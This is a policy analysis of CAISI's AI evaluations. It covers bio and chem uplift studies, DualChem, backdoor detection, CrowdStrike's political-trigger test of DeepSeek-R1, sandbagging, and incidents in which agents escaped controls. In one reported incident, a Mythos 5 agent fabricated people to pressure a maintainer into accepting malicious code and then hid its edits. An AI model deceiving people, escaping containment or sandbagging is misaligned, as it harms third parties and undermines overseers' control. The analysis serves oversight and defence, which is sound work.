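CAISI scored GLM-5.2's biology answers for willingness and detail without checking whether they were correct. Suppose one model answers every dangerous question but is usually wrong, while another refuses 95% of them and answers the rest correctly. The first model looks far worse on a refusal test, but a criminal who keeps rewording the question would learn more from the second. Even a correct answer adds little risk if the same information is in a textbook or if the reader lacks the skill to use it.

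An uplift study measures the danger more directly. Researchers choose a proxy task, a harmless task that needs much the same skills as the harmful one, and randomly assign volunteers to do it with or without the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more capable or more determined. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and found that some control groups had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts. The same model would show less uplift when compared with a group that could consult experts.

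### How few participants leave the answer open

Suppose 20 people try a task with a model and 20 without it. Eight of the first group (40%) and four of the second (20%) succeed, so the model seems to have doubled the success rate. The standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20), or about 14 percentage points.

| People in each group | Measured uplift (points) | 95% confidence interval (points) |
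|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | −8 to +48 |
| 55 | 20 | +3 to +37 |
| 200 | 20 | +11 to +29 |

With 20 people in each group, a study could get the same result from a model that makes people slightly worse at the task or from one that helps them enormously. A government would respond very differently to those two models.

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per group if split evenly. If a model doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, a study of that size would show no statistically significant difference more than a third of the time. Rerunning a benchmark takes only computing time, but each extra participant in an uplift study has to be recruited, supervised and usually paid.

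### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study in which the research organization Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

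Only nine people finished, so the trial couldn't show whether the models were useless or helped enough to be worrying. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, the models would have raised the success rate from about 7% to about 17%.

Among the 64 people in each group who stayed for the whole trial, 80% of those with AI models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. The difference was less certain when the researchers counted everyone, including those who left early, and they found no significant difference on the other tasks. Testing several tasks also makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance.

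In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' chat records and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes one task that began with choosing materials on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with access to models had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most failed because they lacked practical skill.

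Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). The models had often given wrong advice, which illustrates why willingness to answer is a poor measure of danger, since an answer can be detailed and relevant but still wrong.

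According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. They can't say how much more, because some of the volunteers who went wrong early might have failed later anyway. Even so, the 2025 result is weak reassurance about current open-weight models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about half a year after the trial began. If models' skill in biology has kept pace with their general ability, GLM-5.2 would give better advice than the models the volunteers used.

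### Biology on a computer

Models helped beginners much more when the work required no laboratory. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), beginners worked on computer-based problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

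The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. A benchmark of the model alone would therefore have overstated how well these beginners could do with it, at least until they learned to use it better. In the laboratory, the remaining advantage was too small for Active Site's trial to detect. An evaluator could truthfully report a high score, a fourfold improvement or no significant effect, depending on which of these tests it ran.

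Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an opinion survey rather than a count of refusals, but it agrees with the evidence that ordinary wording gets past many safeguards.

### The draft guidance on uplift

On November 24, 2026, almost 18 months after Lutnick set out the mandate, CAISI released draft practices for measuring uplift. The draft, NIST SP 2400-801, is open for comments until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Guidance on method can't fill the gap in results by itself, but evaluators badly need to agree on how to measure uplift.

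The interviews by Paskov and colleagues show how studies can go wrong. Volunteers in the control group can secretly use a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the experimental drug on their own. People also get better at using AI, so a finding of no uplift among beginners may not hold six months later. Developers can also change a model during a study. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more often, but could no longer get the earlier version.

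Open weights solve that last problem because CAISI can run the same copy throughout a study. In this respect, PRC models are better subjects for uplift research than the American models that CAISI uses through cloud services.

The remaining difficulty is that uplift trials are slow. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 31 days after the model's release, when an eight-week trial that began on release day would have been just over half finished. A sensible compromise would be one large uplift study a year on the best downloadable model, with quicker tests of newer models in between.

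No single study can rule out danger, because researchers have to choose one route to a harmful result and leave out the others. They also cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals with different motives. A study that finds large uplift on a realistic task is therefore much stronger evidence than one that finds none.

### DualChem

The most substantial published work on chemistry linked to CAISI is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI released on October 28, 2026. Scale developed it under a research agreement signed in February 2025, before Lutnick's mandate. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government experts helped decide the scope and question categories.

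DualChem has 600 questions written by chemistry experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. Most safety benchmarks use openly harmful requests, but these questions could come from either an honest chemist or a criminal. For example, a student and a poisoner may both need to know how to purify a product. The questions are not public.

Scale tested more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that they answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average and that the best answered about 67%. To measure uplift, Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one.

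A rise of 16 points is large, but it is hard to tell how much danger it adds. Suppose a project has five steps, each as hard as a typical question, and one mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 32% of the time would finish 0.3% of such projects. At 48%, they would finish 2.5%, which is more than seven times as many but still few. Real chemists can correct their mistakes, which raises both numbers, but they also have to do the work by hand, which DualChem doesn't test. Sehwag gives no margin of error for the uplift figures, so they are best treated as approximate.

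Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway. This is not a fault in itself, since most people who ask such questions are presumably honest, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. Scale's researchers also expected a model to refuse more often when it rated the risk high and the benefit low, but they told FedScoop that they found no such pattern, which is more troubling. The models' ratings of the risk's severity also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

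Scale sells testing services and told FedScoop that it could build similar benchmarks in any field the government wanted, so it has a commercial reason to show that such benchmarks are needed. CAISI could check the result by running DualChem on the next PRC model. It could publish the total score next to those of American models without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

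A backdoor is harder to find than a dangerous ability because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Suppose a model writes sabotaged code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one in every million ordinary prompts. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including the phrase.

Testing every possible trigger phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about three million years. The trigger might also be a date, a company's name or a particular style of code.

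In an ordinary program, a reviewer might find a backdoor by spotting the line that checks for a secret password. Open weights let testers examine a model's inner workings, but whatever produces a backdoor's behavior is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what those numbers do just by reading them.

Any detection method also needs a known error rate. Suppose one in 100 models has a backdoor, and a detector catches 80% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag eight with backdoors and about 50 without, so a flagged model would have about a 14% chance of containing a backdoor. CAISI could measure these rates by planting backdoors in copies of open-weight models and asking a separate team to find them. The results would apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, and a foreign intelligence agency might use a better design.

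### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

Testers are much more likely to find a hidden backdoor if they can guess its trigger. The American security company CrowdStrike guessed that political subjects sensitive in China might affect the quality of the code that DeepSeek's R1 writes. It published its results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added phrases unrelated to the programming, such as a statement that the code was for a company in Taiwan. It paired each task with each of 121 combinations of phrases and ran every resulting prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the answers to check the automated grader, which identified vulnerable code with 91%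 accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without the added phrases, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike reported that references to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Each combination produced 250 answers, so a rise of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors if the answers were independent. Among 120 harmless combinations, one or two would show a rise that large by chance. The clustering of effects around subjects the Chinese government dislikes is stronger evidence, because chance would not explain it. The grader could also have reacted to political words left in the code, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention removing them before grading.

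R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 sometimes planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without an outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure programs for particular groups. It suggested that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the party line, that the model learned to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model behave badly in other areas.

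The small size of the effect is also evidence against sabotage. A saboteur would want the trigger to work nearly every time, but R1 still wrote acceptable code in almost three-quarters of the Tibet cases. The cause matters greatly to a government deciding whether to accuse DeepSeek of an attack, but a Uyghur organization's insecure website is equally easy to break into either way.

CAISI has come close to this kind of test once, in its censorship evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers changed with the language of the question, much as R1's code changed with CrowdStrike's phrases. CAISI could run a similar comparison on code. The 30,250 short requests would cost far less than an uplift study, but they would miss any trigger that nobody had thought to try.

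### Secret work or missing methods

Secrecy may explain some of the missing biology and chemistry results. Three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. CAISI's agreements with American developers allow testing in classified settings. Its work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations also covers national-security cases, according to ExecutiveGov.

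But Lutnick asked CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations, and other organizations have published useful overall results without giving instructions to criminals, including DualChem's scores and the completion rates in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Secrecy is also not evidence that the work took place. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of its government testing, the British institute, not CAISI, tested the safeguards against biological misuse.

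A lack of testing methods better explains why little has been published on backdoors. No amount of ordinary testing can show that a model has no hidden trigger, so a government office would be unwise to certify a model as clean on that basis. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them, with comments due by December 18. Shared terms will help researchers compare their work, but a buyer can't use them to determine whether a particular model is safe.

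Neither explanation covers the simpler tests. CAISI could have looked for CrowdStrike's effect in every PRC model it downloaded, using public methods and without revealing secrets. The most likely explanation for these is that a small office with a long list of assignments put hacking first. Hacking tests are quick and need no volunteers or laboratory, and software can check whether an attack worked.

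CAISI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a yearly list of the subjects it had tested and the kind of test it used, without any results. An entry such as "biology, uplift study, 200 participants, results classified" would show Congress that the work existed while giving an attacker almost no information.

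## Risks the mandate does not name: loss of control, deception and harm to the public

Lutnick's list includes biology, chemical weapons and backdoors, but not models that act against instructions, deceive the people overseeing them or speed up AI research. It also omits harms to ordinary users, such as discrimination or encouragement of self-harm. Other organizations have built tests for several of these omitted risks, but NIST's list of CAISI's releases includes no test of any of them since June 2025.

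### What the missing tests would measure

An evaluator can test whether an AI agent respects its limits by giving it a hard task and a boundary, such as a computer it must not touch, and counting how often it crosses the boundary. UK AISI published a simulated test of this general kind in September 2026 and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on.

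CAISI's 2025 study of cheating by AI agents came closest to examining these risks, but an agent can look up the answer to a hacking puzzle without attacking anyone or leaving the computers it was given.

Small tests easily miss rare behavior, just as they miss a backdoor's trigger. An agent that crosses a boundary in one run out of 10,000 would almost certainly pass a test of 100 runs, but it would cross that boundary about 100 times if a developer ran it a million times.

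Deception needs different tests because a model may "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, to hide an ability. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains some models to underperform and another tries to identify them. UK AISI used such a game to compare ten detection methods. An evaluator can also give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If, for example, the model deleted protected files in 1% of the runs that look like tests and 6% of the runs that look real, an ordinary evaluation that looks like a test would understate the deletion rate sixfold.

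CAISI has a reason to run these tests even under a narrow reading of its mandate, because its hacking scores are useful only if they reflect what the models can do. If a model performed below its ability on ExploitBench, CAISI would underestimate a danger that Lutnick did name.

Tests of AI research ability give a model a problem, such as making a training program faster, and compare its result with a human expert's. The old institute ran one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. CAISI's current software benchmarks cover part of this ability, but not choosing experiments or interpreting them. Research ability also affects CAISI's estimates of the American lead, because a straight line through past releases will forecast the gap poorly if American models speed up their developers' research more than Chinese models do.

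Discrimination is fairly easy to measure. Suppose a model screens 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It treats both applicants alike in 900 pairs, and in 65 of the other 100 it favors the applicant whose name is associated with one ethnic group. An unbiased model would produce a split this uneven or worse less than 1% of the time. To assess how a model responds to users at risk of self-harm, testers could simulate long conversations with an increasingly distressed user and ask clinicians to rate the replies.

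CAISI left out discrimination because Lutnick asked for evaluations of national-security risks, not because discrimination is impossible to demonstrate. People who work on security do not always separate discrimination from national-security risks so sharply. In slides on NIST's website, In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, lists discrimination next to "unauthorized decisions" among the unintentional failures of AI.

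### The incident at the British institute

In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks that it uses for hacking tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
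| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

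UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were meant to measure the most the models could do. UK AISI had not told the agents not to deceive people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the intended limits. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

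Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. UK AISI also could not determine when the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent that hides its actions because it believes it is playing a game is less alarming than one that does so knowing a real person is reading, but the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code in both cases.

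The institute stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. In a follow-up study, UK AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures contributed to the incident. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it has been given. Anthropic, which developed the model, also analyzed the incident.

### OpenAI's September pause

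On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its network restrictions while working on an information-search task. It was not supposed to have internet access but found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's technical report, which says the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the automatic stop also failed. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models until it had fixed the gap and retested its defenses by attacking them again. In October it said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

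Questions to a chatbot do little harm, but the timing is more worrying because OpenAI had announced tighter security only 33 days earlier, after the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them" in July and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to Kahn, thousands of agents got out of the test environment and hundreds joined the attack. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

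Every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require a pause. UK AISI's results don't disprove this, because it had turned some of those guardrails off, but they show that Mythos 5's training alone was not enough.

Agents that exceed their limits are therefore a demonstrable risk, even if "demonstrable" covers only risks already shown to be real. Staff stopped the agents in all three cases, so the incidents don't demonstrate loss of control in its strongest sense, an AI that people can no longer stop. The evidence also comes from developers' and testers' own computers, often with safeguards reduced, and UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. But CAISI also tests leading models with their filters off, so similar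 incidents could occur in its own tests.

### CAISI's advice on incidents

In October 2026 CAISI joined the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, in publishing advice for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. The table lists them alongside what went wrong earlier in the year.

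| Stage | Practices | Related problem in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond | UK AISI gave agents open internet access |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors | UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live |
| Respond | Keep and analyze evidence; stop the activity | OpenAI's automatic stop failed |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI's August improvements left a gap |
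| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public | OpenAI acknowledged dozens of incidents only after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack |

The advice on technical controls is the most concrete. Developers should give an agent access only to what its task requires, state the task's limits in the agent's instructions, and restrict its network access to an approved list where possible. They should use computers that they discard after a single use, and let agents communicate only through intended channels. Doing so would have made it harder for one British agent to leave accounts for the next. Developers should also assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and have a fast way to shut them down.

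CAISI already follows part of this advice by limiting agents in its hacking tests to approved websites. The limit is meant to prevent cheating, but it also makes it harder for the agents to bother strangers.

To prepare staff, CAISI and its partners recommend drills, severity scores for incidents, channels for outsiders to report problems, and work with independent auditors. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes this advice as especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, the kinds involved in the British and OpenAI incidents.

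NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, so an agent's uninstructed attack on a stranger counts even if nobody had forbidden it. If an attacker hijacks an agent or plants a backdoor in it, the resulting actions count as instructed, so CAISI's hijacking tests measure a different problem. For example, an agent that sends a customer's money to a thief because of a malicious email has followed the thief's instructions. It would cause a control incident if it made an unauthorized payment just to finish its own task.

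The definition officially recognizes a risk missing from Lutnick's list, but the subject was not entirely new to CAISI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, quotes the Action Plan's call for federal planning in case AI systems fail. The White House had assigned part of that work to NIST "including CAISI". The workshop had more than 400 participants and took place two months before the attack on Hugging Face. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the resulting report covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

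The October document therefore expands CAISI's advice more than its testing. A developer can use it to decide how to contain an agent, but not to find out which of two models is more likely to need containing. CAISI and its partners also left severity scores for future work. Without a common scale, one company might report a blocked connection attempt while another reports only successful break-ins.

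### Reasons to keep the mandate narrow

CAISI is small and has published little even on some of the risks it was told to study. Adding deception, AI research and self-harm could leave it with a dozen thinly staffed programs. A narrow list of risks also makes responsibility clearer. If CAISI misses a model's ability to break into power companies, Congress knows whom to question. Responsibility would be less clear for discrimination and consumer protection, because several other agencies already enforce those laws.

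Hacking results are also easier to interpret. An evaluator can check whether a program took over the target computer, but to call an action deceptive, the evaluator has to judge what the model intended and believed. UK AISI had full records of its agents' behavior and still couldn't determine whether they knew their targets were real. This difficulty is a good reason to publish counts of actions, such as how many times an agent accessed a forbidden computer, instead of verdicts about motives. It is a weaker reason to avoid the subject, since actions can be counted without judging motives.

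Other organizations study much of what CAISI leaves out. UK AISI has tested whether models would sabotage safety research, copy themselves or flatter their users, and the alignment research fund it runs with partners has reached £27 million. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are allowed to publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential details and ask for delays.

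### Comparing companies

Assessors inside one company can't alone show how it compares with its rivals. Suppose company A reports 40 control incidents in 10 million hours of agent activity, while company B reports ten in 500,000 hours. Company B reports fewer incidents, but its agents cause them five times as often (20 per million hours against four). Comparing the two requires both companies' incidents and hours, counted in the same way. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, which makes it look less safe.

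Supporters of a wider mandate argue that only a government can collect such figures. A private group with access to several companies could also do it if all of them agreed, but companies are more likely to give confidential figures to a public body than to each other, and a government can eventually require what it now requests. CAISI already has agreements with most of the major American developers, and it recommends notifying the government of incidents. It would still have to publish the comparison, which it has rarely done for American models.

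CAISI could start with a small test of whether Chinese models stay within set limits, and it would not need anyone's permission. It already runs them on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. It could add a few computers belonging to a fictional neighboring business, tell the agent to leave them alone, and count how often it attacks them. The result would be especially useful for open-weight models, because Z.ai, for example, cannot shut down a copy of GLM-5.3 that misbehaves on someone else's server.

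### Proposals for a wider system

The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to choose the auditors for AI developers, instead of letting the developers choose their own. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent and use their own expertise, and that relying on an agency's own testers is therefore riskier than before. A clearinghouse under government oversight would also face political pressure, but officials would find it harder to silence several accredited auditors than to withhold one office's reports, if the auditors had a right to publish.

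The Federation of American Scientists' other proposal is to have federally funded research centers check the NSA's hacking tests, while government agencies keep the final decisions. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. The Federation concedes that adding another assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability, so the centers would need a broader assignment before they could test for sabotage or sandbagging.

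OpenAI has asked for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as the ones in those industries. A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing, so the requirement would be much more useful if CAISI or another outside body had the staff to check the evidence and the authority to reject it.
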